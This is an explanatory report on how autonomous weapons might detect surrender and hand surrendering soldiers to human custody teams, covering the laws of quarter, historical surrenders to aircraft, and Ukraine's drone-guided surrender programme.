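# Alerting Forces and Arranging Custody When an Autonomous Weapon Detects Surrender

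## Surrender, quarter and weapons that cannot take prisoners

A soldier surrenders when he stops fighting and gives himself up to the enemy. The laws of war then forbid the enemy to attack him, and the duty to spare him is called quarter. Usually, enemy soldiers nearby see his raised hands, shout instructions, search him for weapons and walk him to the rear. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, can do very little of this. Suppose a soldier throws down his rifle and raises his hands to a small armed drone when the troops on the drone's side are several kilometres away. The drone can hold its fire, but it cannot tie his hands or lead him anywhere. If it flies away, he is left in the open between two armies and can pick up the rifle again.

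One proposed answer is for the weapon to stop its attack, mark the location and alert human soldiers who can come and take custody. Whether that would work depends partly on what the law requires at the moment of surrender and partly on how much of the job a machine can do.

### The rules on quarter and surrender

The regulations attached to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered after laying down his arms or losing his means of defence (Article 23(c)). They also forbid declaring that no quarter will be given (Article 23(d)). Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states, restates both rules. Article 40 bars ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 41(1) protects from attack anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out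 of the fight"). Under Article 41(2), a person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if unconsciousness, wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. He is protected only as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Article 41 applies to each attack on each person, so a force that routinely takes prisoners still breaches it if one of its weapons kills someone who is surrendering. Article 40 concerns how a force fights as a whole, and applies when the failure to spare such people is built into its method. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes these treaties, sees this danger in autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, says that using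 weapons that cannot recognise surrender may amount to denying quarter, especially if a force deploys them in swarms, because they could be expected to strike many people who were already out of the fight.

Not every state has joined the Protocol, but customary law binds those that haven't to most of the same rules. Henckaerts (2005), in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, explains that customary rules bind all states whether or not they have ratified the treaties. In Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, Rule 46 bans denying quarter, and Rule 47 bans attacking people hors de combat, with the same two conditions about hostile acts and escape. Both rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

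Rule 47 covers persons "who are recognized as hors de combat". Article 41(1) of the Protocol also covers those who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, a difference that could matter for autonomous weapons. Under the Protocol's wording, a force cannot excuse a killing merely by showing that its weapon failed to register the person's raised hands. The test is whether the attacker should have noticed them. When no human was watching, it is not obvious whether that depends on what the sensor could detect or on what a soldier in the same spot could have seen.

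The ICRC defines surrender as "a unilateral act", meaning that it needs no agreement from the other side, but states and lawyers dispute whether it counts when the enemy has no feasible way of accepting it. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, points out that the treaties do not fully specify what makes a surrender effective. He also notes that the rule bars the enemy from directly attacking people who have surrendered but does not oblige the enemy to detain them. A weapon that cannot take prisoners can therefore, in principle, obey the rule by not shooting people who surrender.

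A soldier who has surrendered is hors de combat, but he becomes a prisoner of war, with a prisoner's claims to food, shelter and medical care, only when he has "fallen into the power" of the enemy. A commentary by the lawyer Michael Cottier, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces, treats the ban on attack as the rule that covers the interval between surrender and capture. That interval may last a minute when a soldier surrenders to an infantry squad, but with a machine it lasts until people arrive.

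### Three stages, and how far a weapon can go in them

*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) gives the most practical account of what happens from the moment someone raises their hands to their arrival at a prisoner-of-war camp. It divides a surrender into three stages and lists what soldiers should do in each. The paper comes from DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises states on their security forces.

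Attempted surrender comes first. The person giving up is responsible for making his intention unmistakable. The opposing soldiers stop shooting at him, but keep their guns pointed at him and cover the surroundings.

The soldiers then begin processing him. They tell him to put his weapons down before he approaches and to walk, not run. They may have him lie on the ground or stand against a wall. Then they restrain him and search him for hidden weapons and for documents of intelligence value. Jasutis and colleagues advise against blindfolding captives or putting bags over their heads, since they may think they are about to be executed and start to fight.

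The surrender is complete once the captors are satisfied that it is genuine and unconditional and that the captives no longer pose a threat. The captors then document the captives and either hand them to the military police or move them somewhere safe.

These stages track physical control and are a poor guide to when legal protection starts. The DCAF paper is not quite consistent on that point. Jasutis and colleagues describe the third stage as if the ban on attack began at completion, but in a worked example they apply it from the moment a soldier has clearly expressed the intention to surrender. Article 41 supports the earlier moment.

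An autonomous weapon can do most of the first stage, because it can stop attacking and keep watch. It could also do parts of the second, using a loudspeaker to tell a man to drop his rifle and walk slowly, and a camera to record whether he does. But an aircraft cannot search him, and everything afterwards depends on the search. Until someone has checked him for a grenade, nobody can safely conclude that he poses no threat, and the surrender is not complete until somebody reaches that conclusion. Moving him, sheltering him and treating his wounds also require people.

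### Autonomous weapons and remotely operated drones

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition of an autonomous weapon given above the "standard view" and trace it to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, adding that the system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. The definition is still disputed. In 2017 the British defence ministry used a much narrower one, counting as autonomous only a system able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view is so broad that it covers landmines.

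The broad definition of an autonomous weapon is the useful one for surrender, because what matters to a person surrendering is whether someone chose to attack him at that moment or a sensor reading triggered the strike. A weapon that a human supervisor can stop still counts as autonomous if it would attack without the supervisor doing anything.

Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely operated drone has no crew aboard, but a human operator watches through its camera and decides when it uses force. The ICRC says that autonomy in other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a target defined beforehand, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Jasutis and colleagues stress that Ukrainian operators controlled the drones to which Russian soldiers have surrendered in Ukraine.

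Nearly all the practical evidence about surrendering to machines concerns remotely operated drones of this kind. It is good evidence of how soldiers signal to an aircraft, how the aircraft can guide them and who collects them. In each case a person recognised the surrender, so the evidence does not show that a machine can do so by itself.

The lack of cases involving autonomous weapons reflects how forces use them. According to the ICRC, they are typically used against missiles, radars, warships and other military objects, almost always with a human supervising in real time. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban their use against human targets, but its proposals would still allow them to attack tanks, which have crews. In an example from Jasutis and colleagues, a tank commander who wants to surrender might turn the main gun away from the enemy and order everyone out of the vehicle. A weapon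 that identifies targets by shape would still recognize the vehicle as a tank.

### Why surrender is hard for a machine to recognise

Signals of surrender vary. Dropping one's weapon and raising both hands comes closest to a standard, and in *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008) the European Court of Human Rights treated raised hands as the minimum. But a soldier caught by surprise may raise his arms with a rifle still slung on him, and that can also count as surrender. White flags are more ambiguous, since Belgium, France and Cameroon are among the states that treat one as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Some people who deserve protection give no signal at all because they are unconscious.

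Context also changes what a movement means. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon to raise his hands and another who is about to shoulder one and fire. The two can look alike in sensor data. Jasutis and colleagues set soldiers a harder test question, in which forty enemy soldiers lay down their arms and walk towards your trench, and at fifty metres twenty of them begin to run at you. They may be attacking, or they may be running from their own side, which has started shooting at them for surrendering. The suggested answer depends on the surrounding facts, including whether anybody had told them to walk slowly, which an image of running men would not show.

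In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the fullest early account of the difficulty, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued that recognising surrender means recognising several intentions at once. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under enemy control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. The observer must also tell real intentions from feigned ones. People are good at reading intentions, and Sparrow thought machines would struggle to come close.

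Sparrow also had a more basic worry, that computer vision could not reliably pick out objects from a moving platform in natural light, and expected the whole problem to stay hard for perhaps several decades. The worry about computer vision is now dated. Software that tracks people's limbs in live video is common, and detecting a pair of raised arms in clear view is no longer unusual. General-purpose AI models can also describe what people in a video appear to be doing, which goes somewhat beyond matching shapes.

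The case today therefore rests much more on judging context than on seeing the gesture, and the ICRC emphasizes that only humans can reliably judge the context in which a gesture takes place. This may be too sweeping. The supporting argument concerns weapons that work from a "generalized target profile", such as a shape or a heat signature, and it is strong against those but weaker against a system that can take in a whole scene. Still, good results on clear footage do not automatically carry over to smoke, darkness and an enemy with reason to deceive. Better software also does not change the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will strike, or when. The lawfulness of each strike has to be settled in advance, for people whose status can change within seconds.

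Sparrow set out three possible standards for how well an autonomous weapon would have to recognize surrender: as well as soldiers actually do in the field, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He did not choose between them, though he noted that someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept the first.

### The handoff in outline

A handoff makes the weapon's task somewhat easier. It only has to detect a possible surrender, stop its attack, and leave the rest to people, including establishing whether the surrender is real. The weapon is still autonomous, since its other attacks need no human approval. But the handoff helps only those whose signals the weapon detects. Sparrow made this objection to weapons that would consult a human in doubtful cases, because a weapon that wrongly classified a surrendering person as fighting would not flag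 the case as doubtful and so would not consult anyone.

Why not let the weapon hold its fire and move on, if the law requires no more than that? Sparrow, who was writing about ethics and left the law to others, thought the consequences could be disastrous. Soldiers who knew that a machine could not take them prisoner might surrender whenever one appeared, at no cost to their part in the war. With no manned unit near enough to collect them, he thought, they would even be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Their enemy would then come to suspect a trick in every surrender to a machine, and the people who meant it would pay for that. Sending soldiers to collect them is meant to keep surrender worth honouring. The steps would run as follows:

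1. The weapon detects a possible surrender and pauses its attack on that person.
2. It records the location and the time.
3. It sends an alert with these details to human forces.
4. The people who receive the alert assess it and stop their side's other weapons from firing at the place, for example by declaring a no-fire area, which their own units may not fire into without special permission.
5. The surrendering person waits, possibly under the weapon's watch, while a custody team sets out.
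6. The custody team searches, restrains and removes the person. If no team can get there, the force lets the person go unharmed.

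## Earlier surrenders to aircraft, and who collected the prisoners

People have been surrendering to aircraft since at least 1941, and someone else has always had to collect them. In each case below, a person saw the signal from a cockpit or on a drone operator's screen, so the cases test only the later steps of the handoff. They are a fair test of those steps because the aircrews, like an autonomous weapon, could not physically detain a prisoner.

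### U-570, August 1941

The German submarine U-570 surrendered to a British aircraft on 27 August 1941, about 80 miles south of Iceland. According to the Naval Historical Review (1997), the crew of one Hudson patrol aircraft saw the boat dive, dropped smoke markers and reported the sighting. Two hours later a second Hudson found the boat surfacing almost directly beneath it. The British official narrative, transcribed by forum member Liberator (2007) in *Surrender of U 570*, puts this second sighting at 10:50. The second Hudson's pilot, Squadron Leader Thompson, attacked at once.

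The damaged boat could not dive again. MaritimeQuest's *Daily Event for August 27* describes the Hudson making several machine-gun passes before Thompson saw one German waving a white shirt and another with a board painted white. Ships traditionally surrender by lowering their flag, so the crew were improvising, but Thompson understood. He ordered his gunners to hold their fire, began to circle and told his base in Iceland what had happened. Two destroyers and four trawlers set out.

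U-570's captain had meanwhile radioed Admiral Dönitz, the head of the German submarine force, that he was under air attack and unable to dive. Dönitz sent another submarine, U-82, to help, but the aircraft prevented it from surfacing. The aircraft therefore kept rescuers away as well as holding the prisoners in place.

Accounts of the wait differ. British Official Wireless' *Surrender Follows Four Attacks*, a news report from that September, says the Hudson watched the submarine alone for nearly four hours, after which a Catalina flying boat "acted as gaoler" with help from other aircraft for nearly ten more. MaritimeQuest puts the wait at almost eleven hours. Either way, the watch continued after the first aircraft left because others took over. The RAF Museum's *Squadron Leader J.J. Thompson*, a catalogue entry for a recording Thompson made two weeks later, confirms that he circled until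 the Catalina relieved him. Photographs on the U-boat Archive site, taken on 28 August, show a line passing from a trawler to the German crew. The ships took the Germans off as prisoners and towed the boat to Iceland. The Royal Navy later put it into service as HMS *Graph*.

This handoff went about as well as one can, and the setting helped a great deal. The submarine could not dive, so it was easy to find again, and its crew had nowhere to go. They also surrendered as a unit, so Thompson did not have to work out who had given up and who was still fighting.

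### Faylaka Island, 1991

The first surrenders to an uncrewed aircraft came half a century later, in the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled to a Pioneer drone that they wanted to give up. The Pioneer was a small, unarmed, remotely operated aircraft that US battleships used to see where their shells were landing.

Accounts of the incident disagree on most details. The U.S. Navy's history of the war credits the drone of the battleship *Missouri*, whose operators saw hundreds of soldiers waving white flags, and places the event after the cease-fire of 28 February. The Smithsonian credits the *Wisconsin*'s drone and mentions only "several" soldiers, who signalled as it made a low pass. HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation*, a chronology, reports that forty Iraqis, believing the *Wisconsin*'s drone had a crew, surrendered to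 it on 27 February, but does not name the island. These accounts may describe more than one incident. In a popular version of the story, the drone's operators called the captain of the *Wisconsin* to ask what to do with the men, which would mean that nobody had planned for prisoners.

The record is much clearer on how the garrison left the island. *Al-Wafrah Forest and Faylakah Island*, part of Westermeyer's *Liberating Kuwait*, the Marine Corps history of the campaign, describes two Marine helicopters flying over Faylaka on 2 March. They broadcast a surrender message through loudspeakers, and nobody shot at them. The next morning helicopter crews saw white flags, and the Iraqis gathered in a communications compound. Marines landed at 08:00, and the Iraqi commander formally surrendered at 14:30. The Marines then flew the garrison, a naval infantry brigade of just over 1,400 men, to the USS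 *Ogden*, where they searched the prisoners, fed them and checked who needed medical care.

If the 27 February entry does refer to Faylaka, the men who signalled to the drone waited about four days to be collected. The sea kept them on the island, and the cease-fire probably kept them safe, because it gave American gunners no reason to go on shelling. According to a U.S. Navy chronology, the *Wisconsin*'s drone gathered intelligence on the island's defences before the evacuation, so the landing force had recent information about them.

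The same approach failed in the Al-Wafrah forest in southern Kuwait that week. An estimated 70 to 100 Iraqis were still holding out there, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *With Marine Forces Afloat in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. Helicopters dropped leaflets and broadcast news of the cease-fire, and one played music and appeals to surrender through the night. None of the Iraqis gave up, in Westermeyer's account, and some shot at the Marines who came to clear the forest. A booby trap wounded one Marine. Anyone sent to collect prisoners after an appeal or signal from the air could also face gunfire and booby traps.

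### Surrenders to helicopters in 1991

Crewed helicopters took part in several surrenders during the same war. In the best-documented one, on 26 February, a Marine Cobra gunship escorted six Iraqis with a white flag to waiting Marines from Task Force Troy. The helicopter stayed with the prisoners until the Marines took custody, so there was no gap in which anyone could lose track of them or mistake them for fighters.

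More often, helicopters frightened people into surrendering to someone else. Gunship attacks around Al-Wafrah led fourteen Iraqis to give up on 25 February, and nineteen more surrendered to a Marine battalion the next day after further air attacks. According to We Are The Mighty, a popular military site, Apache gunships from the 1st Battalion of the 227th Aviation Regiment held their fire on the "Highway of Death", the road Iraqi forces were using to retreat from Kuwait, when tank crews showed flags of surrender, and American ground troops then accepted the surrender.

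Buchan mentions a legal study of a less clear case from that war, in which US helicopters attacked Iraqi soldiers on oil platforms. The dispute is over whether the soldiers had effectively expressed an intention to surrender before the attack.

Even a force willing to take custody of prisoners can have too few people to do it. The Marine Corps history describes the 2nd Marine Division taking an estimated 9,000 prisoners early in the ground offensive, far more than it had expected or could handle. Its commander radioed for help, and the Marine commander in the theatre committed his reserve. A headquarters company from that reserve guarded and evacuated about 1,500 Iraqis. Most of these men had not surrendered to aircraft, but the same shortage could arise if a swarm of autonomous weapons reported several hundred surrenders in a morning and someone had to find soldiers to collect the prisoners.

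### The Apache killing of 22 February 2007

The best-known failure happened near Baghdad during the later Iraq war and became public in October 2010, when WikiLeaks released nearly 400,000 US military files. The incident log, as Daily Kos (2010) reproduced it from the *New York Times*, lists events in order but without clock times, so it doesn't show how long the helicopter crew waited for an answer.

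Two men whom the Americans believed had been firing mortars got into a dump truck and headed north. An Apache with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 fired on them, and its crew reported that the men "came out wanting to surrender". The crew then reported that the men had got back into the truck and were driving north again. In the next entry, the crew received clearance to attack the truck, and a lawyer from the 1st Battalion of the 227th advised that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew fired a Hellfire missile and missed. The men ran into a shack. The crew asked for and got a second approval, then destroyed the shack with both men inside. According to a later entry in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011), the crew watched for about twenty more minutes before leaving to refuel and rearm.

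The extracts published by the Bureau and Channel 4 News, which worked on the same files, leave out the entry about the men getting back into the truck. Common Dreams (2010) includes it. The omission matters because someone who tries to escape loses the protection of surrender, and a commander could have argued that these men were escaping. But the lawyer's recorded reason was much broader, and would have applied equally if they had stood still beside the truck with their hands up. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) explains that the lawyer's view was the minority one in a long-running legal argument. The log also has no record of anyone telling the two men that the crew had seen their signal, or what to do next. This is a guess, but they may have driven off because they thought the signal had failed.

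Channel 4 News could not independently verify the files. In the statement the broadcaster published, the Pentagon condemned the leak and did not dispute the files' contents.

The early steps of the handoff worked in this incident. The crew recognised a surrender, reported it and asked for instructions. But the people who received the report treated it as a question about whether an attack was still allowed, and the log contains no sign that anyone asked whether soldiers could collect the men. Written rules did not prevent this. Under the US Army's 2005 *Law of War Handbook*, which Channel 4 News quotes, troops were not to engage anyone who had surrendered, and people could surrender "by any means that communicates the intent to give up".

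Other crews in Iraq handled surrenders better. On 10 January 2007, six weeks earlier, a helicopter crew fired eight rockets at a white truck whose occupants the Americans suspected of planting a bomb. Two men got out and surrendered to the helicopter, and a quick reaction force, a unit kept ready for such calls, detained them. In another log, helicopters from a scout team kept a surrendering man in sight until ground troops arrived to detain him. The *New York Times* counted at least three cases in the files in which people surrendered to helicopters and were not shot. So crews already had a workable practice of watching people who surrendered and waiting for troops to arrive.

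An apparent surrender may also go unreported. A log from 31 July 2004 records a helicopter attack on a vehicle, one man killed at the roadside, and the weapons found there afterwards. Leaked video shows the man getting out of the car with his hands raised or behind his head, apparently giving himself up, before the helicopter fires, but the log doesn't mention this. Military police and a bomb disposal team did reach the site, so soldiers could get there, at least eventually. But no one could have asked them to take a prisoner, because no one had reported a surrender.

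### The *Laconia*, September 1942

The *Laconia* incident shows what can happen when a warship announces where helpless people are, although nobody surrendered in it. On 12 September 1942 the German submarine U-156 torpedoed the British troopship *Laconia* in the South Atlantic. The ship was carrying more than 2,700 people, about 1,800 of them Italian prisoners of war. The submarine's captain, Werner Hartenstein, began pulling survivors out of the water. The next day he broadcast his position in uncoded English and promised not to attack any ship that came to help, provided nobody attacked him.

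Dönitz sent more submarines to help, and the Vichy French authorities sent warships from Dakar. The British in Freetown also picked up the broadcast but suspected a trick. They asked the American air base on Ascension Island to support a rescue, but did not explain that German submarines were already carrying one out.

On 16 September an American bomber from Ascension found U-156 with survivors on its deck, lifeboats in tow and a Red Cross flag on display. The bomber's crew radioed for instructions, and the base ordered them to sink the submarine. One bomb fell among the lifeboats and killed dozens of people. Hartenstein cut the boats loose, put the survivors on his deck into the water and dived. French ships picked up most of those still alive. Dönitz then ordered his submarines to stop rescuing the crews of ships they sank.

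The incident only partly resembles a surrender. U-156 was still a working warship, and the Americans feared for Allied ships heading to the area, but the people in the lifeboats were shipwrecked and so out of the fight. As in the Apache case, the airmen saw something that did not fit an ordinary attack and asked what to do, and the people with authority over them told them to go ahead.

### Staying, collecting and telling others

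| Case | Could the aircraft stay? | Was a custody force near? | Did other forces know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-570, 1941 | Yes, in relays | No, it took many hours to arrive | Base knew, and sent aircraft and ships |
| Faylaka, 1991 | Not clear, and less important after the cease-fire | Offshore; landed 3 March | Yes, by the time of the landing |
| Six Iraqis with a white flag, 1991 | Yes, it escorted them | Yes | Yes, Marines were waiting |
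| White truck, 10 January 2007 | Not recorded | Yes, a quick reaction force | Yes |
| Dump truck, 22 February 2007 | For a time, until it needed fuel and ammunition | Not recorded | Yes, and they approved the attack |
| *Laconia*, 1942 (rescue) | The submarine stayed until the bombing | No, ships took days | Some did, but the Americans on Ascension had no proper warning |

The two longest waits, at sea and on Faylaka, were in places the prisoners could not easily leave, and on Faylaka the fighting had mostly stopped. None of these cases includes a documented wait of several hours on open ground during a battle, but a handoff from an autonomous weapon would often have to work under those conditions. In the successful surrenders on land, troops were close by or a helicopter kept the prisoner in sight.

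Nobody can tell from these cases how often aircraft spare people who try to surrender, because they are only the cases that people recorded. A navy has reason to publicize a surrender to its battleship's drone, while the 2007 killing came to light through a leak and the 2004 log contains no mention of a surrender.

Alerting other forces mattered, but less than how those forces responded. Thompson's base sent ships in response to his report. In February 2007 the headquarters authorised an attack even though it had a report of a surrender, and in 1942 the British had Hartenstein's exact position but didn't believe him. Even if a weapon sent a perfect alert, the people receiving it would still need to decide, preferably before the first alert, that they will respond to a report of surrender by ceasing fire and sending someone to collect the prisoners.

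## Surrender to remotely operated drones and ground robots in Ukraine

In late 2022, Ukraine's army decided to respond to surrenders to its drones and began inviting Russian soldiers to surrender this way. That November, the Ukrainian military released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. In Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone*, a syndicated New York Times report from that December, Petro Yatsenko of Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners of war says nobody had planned this surrender. The military decided to build on it because it had succeeded when so much could have gone wrong.

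The headquarters already ran the "I Want to Live" project, which had opened in September 2022 to help Russian soldiers surrender. Following a drone became one of the ways to do so.

### The "I Want to Live" procedure

A soldier first contacts the project by phone, through its website or through a Telegram chatbot. *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), by the military lawyers David Wallace and Shane Reeves in Articles of War, describes how a handler then arranges a time and place with him. Most soldiers got in touch in the evening, when they had free time. Russia blocked the project's phone numbers and threatened to punish soldiers who used them. According to Командиры Провала's *«Хочу жить»*, an investigation on an anonymous Russian-language website, Russia has also treated voluntary surrender as a separate crime since 24 September 2022, with a sentence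 of up to ten years.

Calling to arrange a surrender does not in itself give a soldier legal protection. Wallace and Reeves point out that he is still a lawful target if he then goes back to his unit. In their view, he is out of the fight once he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows the drone. The Ukrainians know from the appointment where to look and what to expect, but he still has to show on camera that he intends to surrender.

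The Ukrainian General Staff explained the meeting in a video that Business Insider's *Ukrainian army issues instructional video telling Russians how to surrender* (2022) dates to 12 December. The narrator tells soldiers in Russian to reach the agreed place on time and wait for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) quotes the next instruction, to "make eye contact with it" and raise both arms. The operator responds by moving the drone up and down a few metres.

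The log of the 2007 Apache killing near Baghdad contains no such acknowledgement. The up-and-down movement provides one without a loudspeaker or a shared language. An autonomous weapon could easily make the same movement, but the soldier below would have to know what it meant, and he would rely on it as a promise that the weapon would not shoot.

After the acknowledgement, the drone heads for the Ukrainian lines at walking pace and the soldier follows. Командиры Провала describes operators tilting and turning the aircraft to show the direction. The ground he has to cross may be mined, under fire and watched by snipers. The operator can choose a route from above, but the soldier walks it alone, and other Ukrainian units along the way may not know who he is. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two more military lawyers writing for Articles of War, asked how the operator's unit would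 tell those units not to shoot him if he had to take a roundabout route.

There is also a rule for when the guiding drone runs low on battery and flies back to base. The soldier should stay where he is until a replacement arrives, then look at it and raise his arms again. Repeating the signal makes sense because the new drone may have a different operator. But waiting is hard for someone in the open who cannot tell whether the drone left to recharge or was jammed, and does not know how long the next one will take.

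At the end of the walk, Ukrainian soldiers take him prisoner. Ukraine's procedure brings him to the soldiers instead of sending a custody team out to him, so no Ukrainian soldier has to cross the open ground. This is probably the procedure's most useful idea for an autonomous weapon, but it works only if the person can walk and the weapon has the location of a safe place to take him.

I Want to Live's *About the project* advises anyone who cannot contact the project beforehand to head for the nearest Ukrainian position, discard his weapon, raise his hands, hold up a white cloth if he can and shout that he surrenders. He should approach only when the soldiers there tell him to. Most of this would be visible to a drone's camera, but a drone without a microphone could not pick up the shouting.

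Ukraine has worked hard to teach Russian soldiers how to surrender. In 2022 its artillery was firing rockets that each scattered 1,500 leaflets, and the project's Telegram channel had more than 40,000 subscribers. Yatsenko said that Russians going home in prisoner exchanges also received electronic cards with surrender instructions, in case Russia sent them back to the front. A signal that many enemy soldiers have learned should be easier for software to recognise than an improvised one, but it would also be easier to fake.

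### Enquiries and actual surrenders

Ukrainian officials have published figures showing wide interest in the project but very little about surrenders to drones. In December 2022 Andriy Yusov of Ukrainian defence intelligence reported 1.2 million enquiries in about three months. Most came from Russia, and the vast majority were from people considering surrender for themselves or a relative. Yatsenko counted just over 4,300 direct requests for information on how to surrender, or about one for every 280 enquiries.

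Not every direct request came from a soldier ready to surrender. Wallace and Reeves report that some soldiers called only to learn how the process worked in case they needed it later. When the New York Times asked how many Russians had surrendered to drones, Yatsenko would not give a precise number but said it was more than a handful. The newspaper could not verify the figures for requests.

The more recent numbers are larger but no more specific about drones. 24 Канал's *В 2026 году Украина ежемесячно берет в плен* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from October, gives the headquarters' latest figures. More than 50 million people had visited the project's website, and Ukraine took 858 more prisoners than Russia did in the first eight months of 2026. The number of prisoners each side took cannot be calculated from this difference.

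| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries to the project | 1.2 million | December 2022 |
| Direct requests for information on how to surrender | More than 4,300 | December 2022 |
| Surrenders to drones | "More than a handful" | December 2022 |
| Russians captured by any route since the full-scale invasion | More than 10,000 | End of 2025 |
| Ukraine's lead over Russia in prisoners taken | 858 | January to August 2026 |
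| Visitors to the project's website | More than 50 million | October 2026 |

The figure of 10,000 prisoners comes from the same headquarters, as reported by Командиры Провала, and includes men whom Ukrainian infantry captured in the ordinary way. The project's website also mentions "several thousand" soldiers who have surrendered voluntarily. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quoted that phrase in February 2023, so it is not a current count.

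None of these figures separates out the people who followed a drone. The published videos may cover a fair share of them if there were a few dozen, but only a small part if there were several hundred. Nobody can calculate a success rate in either case, because that also requires knowing how many people tried to surrender to a drone and failed.

### Surrenders without an appointment

An autonomous weapon would often encounter people who had not arranged their surrender beforehand. The closest Ukrainian case took place near Bakhmut in spring 2023. *Drone Drops Instructions For Surrender Onto Russian Soldier* (Killmore) describes footage of a Ukrainian drone hunting along a Russian trench line when a soldier threw down his weapon and signalled that he wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians used a second drone to drop him written instructions. He then followed the drone out of the position, past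 several dead bodies.

*Drone Drops Instructions For Surrender To Russian Soldier*, also from the combat-footage website Funker530, describes a very similar surrender, possibly the same one. A Russian soldier, alone among his dead comrades, saw something falling towards him and ran behind a wrecked tank. When the object did not explode, he picked it up, then threw it away in case it had a delayed fuse. Eventually he picked it up again and found a note reading "IF YOU WANT TO LIVE, FOLLOW THE DRONE". He nodded to the drone and followed it back.

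The operator in the Bakhmut case stopped hunting the man and got other people involved, which is roughly what an autonomous weapon would have to do in the handoff. But nobody could pass the man to a custody team until he knew what to do, so someone had to write the note, attach it to another drone and drop it to him. Dropping things is a poor way to reassure a person who expects grenades. An autonomous weapon would need a way to give instructions that the surrendering person would not mistake for an attack, and a loudspeaker is the obvious choice.

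In the summer of 2026, the 425th Separate Assault Regiment used a large quadcopter with a loudspeaker to call on Russian soldiers to surrender near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. According to 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), published on 14 July, the operation lasted two days. Ukrainian mortars shelled the Russian positions first. Drone pilots then sent up the quadcopter and told the Russians to lay down their weapons. Three of them did and followed the drone to the Ukrainian positions, where soldiers bandaged them and gave them water. The prisoners said they could go five days at the front without water.

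The two days cover the whole operation, including the mortar fire, so they don't show how long the men walked, and 24 Канал doesn't give the distance. The regiment had also set out to obtain a surrender. Its pilots had the loudspeaker ready, and the Ukrainians receiving the men had good reason to expect prisoners. An autonomous weapon that came across three men with their hands up would have none of this preparation. Loudspeaker broadcasts can also fail, as they did over the Al-Wafrah forest in 1991.

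Brooks, a former US Marine who analyses combat footage, describes another video released by Ukrainian forces, in which a Russian soldier stripped down to show an armed drone that he had no weapons. The soldier then followed the drone to a Ukrainian position, where troops took him prisoner and gave him medical aid. Stripping let the drone's operator see that he had nothing hidden under his clothes, but demanding this in winter would be cruel, and troops would still want to search him when he arrived.

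In each of these cases, a person had to interpret more than raised hands. The man who found the note nodded to show he understood it, and the man who stripped was responding to a concern he assumed the operator had. Software that recognised only the standard gesture might have paused an attack on either man, but it could easily have missed the rest of the exchange. A man taking off his coat in front of an armed drone might even appear to be reaching for something.

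### Russian accounts

Russia also reports surrenders to its drones. The two accounts from the summer of 2026 come from RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and rely on statements from unnamed Russian officers.

In РИА Новости's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (24 June 2026), a platoon commander from the 589th Guards Motor Rifle Regiment described the surrender of a Ukrainian soldier in a hopeless position in the Dnipropetrovsk sector. He said the soldier raised his hands and a Russian drone accompanied him to Russian positions, where troops took him prisoner. The commander put the soldier's age at about 40 but did not give his name or the date. He told the story while praising the leaflets that Russian drones drop to persuade Ukrainians to surrender, but did not say whether this soldier had read one.

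The sequence closely matches the Ukrainian cases, so it is believable as a description of what drone crews can do. The match also suggests that the technique does not depend on anything peculiar to the Ukrainian army. The account is weaker evidence that this particular surrender took place, because a state news agency in wartime has an obvious interest in publishing such a story.

In the July account, РИА Новости's *Командование ВСУ своим дроном завело солдата в плен* (2026), a Russian drone commander with the call sign Shtorm ("Storm") describes a newly mobilised Ukrainian who had reached the front only a week earlier. His own side was using a drone to guide him to a position. It led him to a house with Russian soldiers inside, and he surrendered to them rather than to a drone. Shtorm guessed that the Ukrainian command had not known that Russians held the house.

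If the story is true, it shows a danger that a surrendering soldier would also face. Someone who follows a drone depends on its operator knowing who holds the ground ahead. If a drone led a prisoner to the wrong house, he might walk back into his own army, which could treat him as a deserter, or into a group of soldiers who did not know he was coming. An autonomous weapon using a map a few hours old could make the same mistake, and there might be nobody watching to correct it.

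### Ground robots

A ground robot can stay beside a prisoner, which a small drone can do only until its battery runs low. It could also carry water, a radio or a wounded man. In an October opinion article, *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive*, the Ukrainian journalist Lisunova (2026) writes that Russian soldiers can already surrender directly to Ukrainian robots, which then escort them towards Ukrainian positions while a small robotic weapon covers the prisoners.

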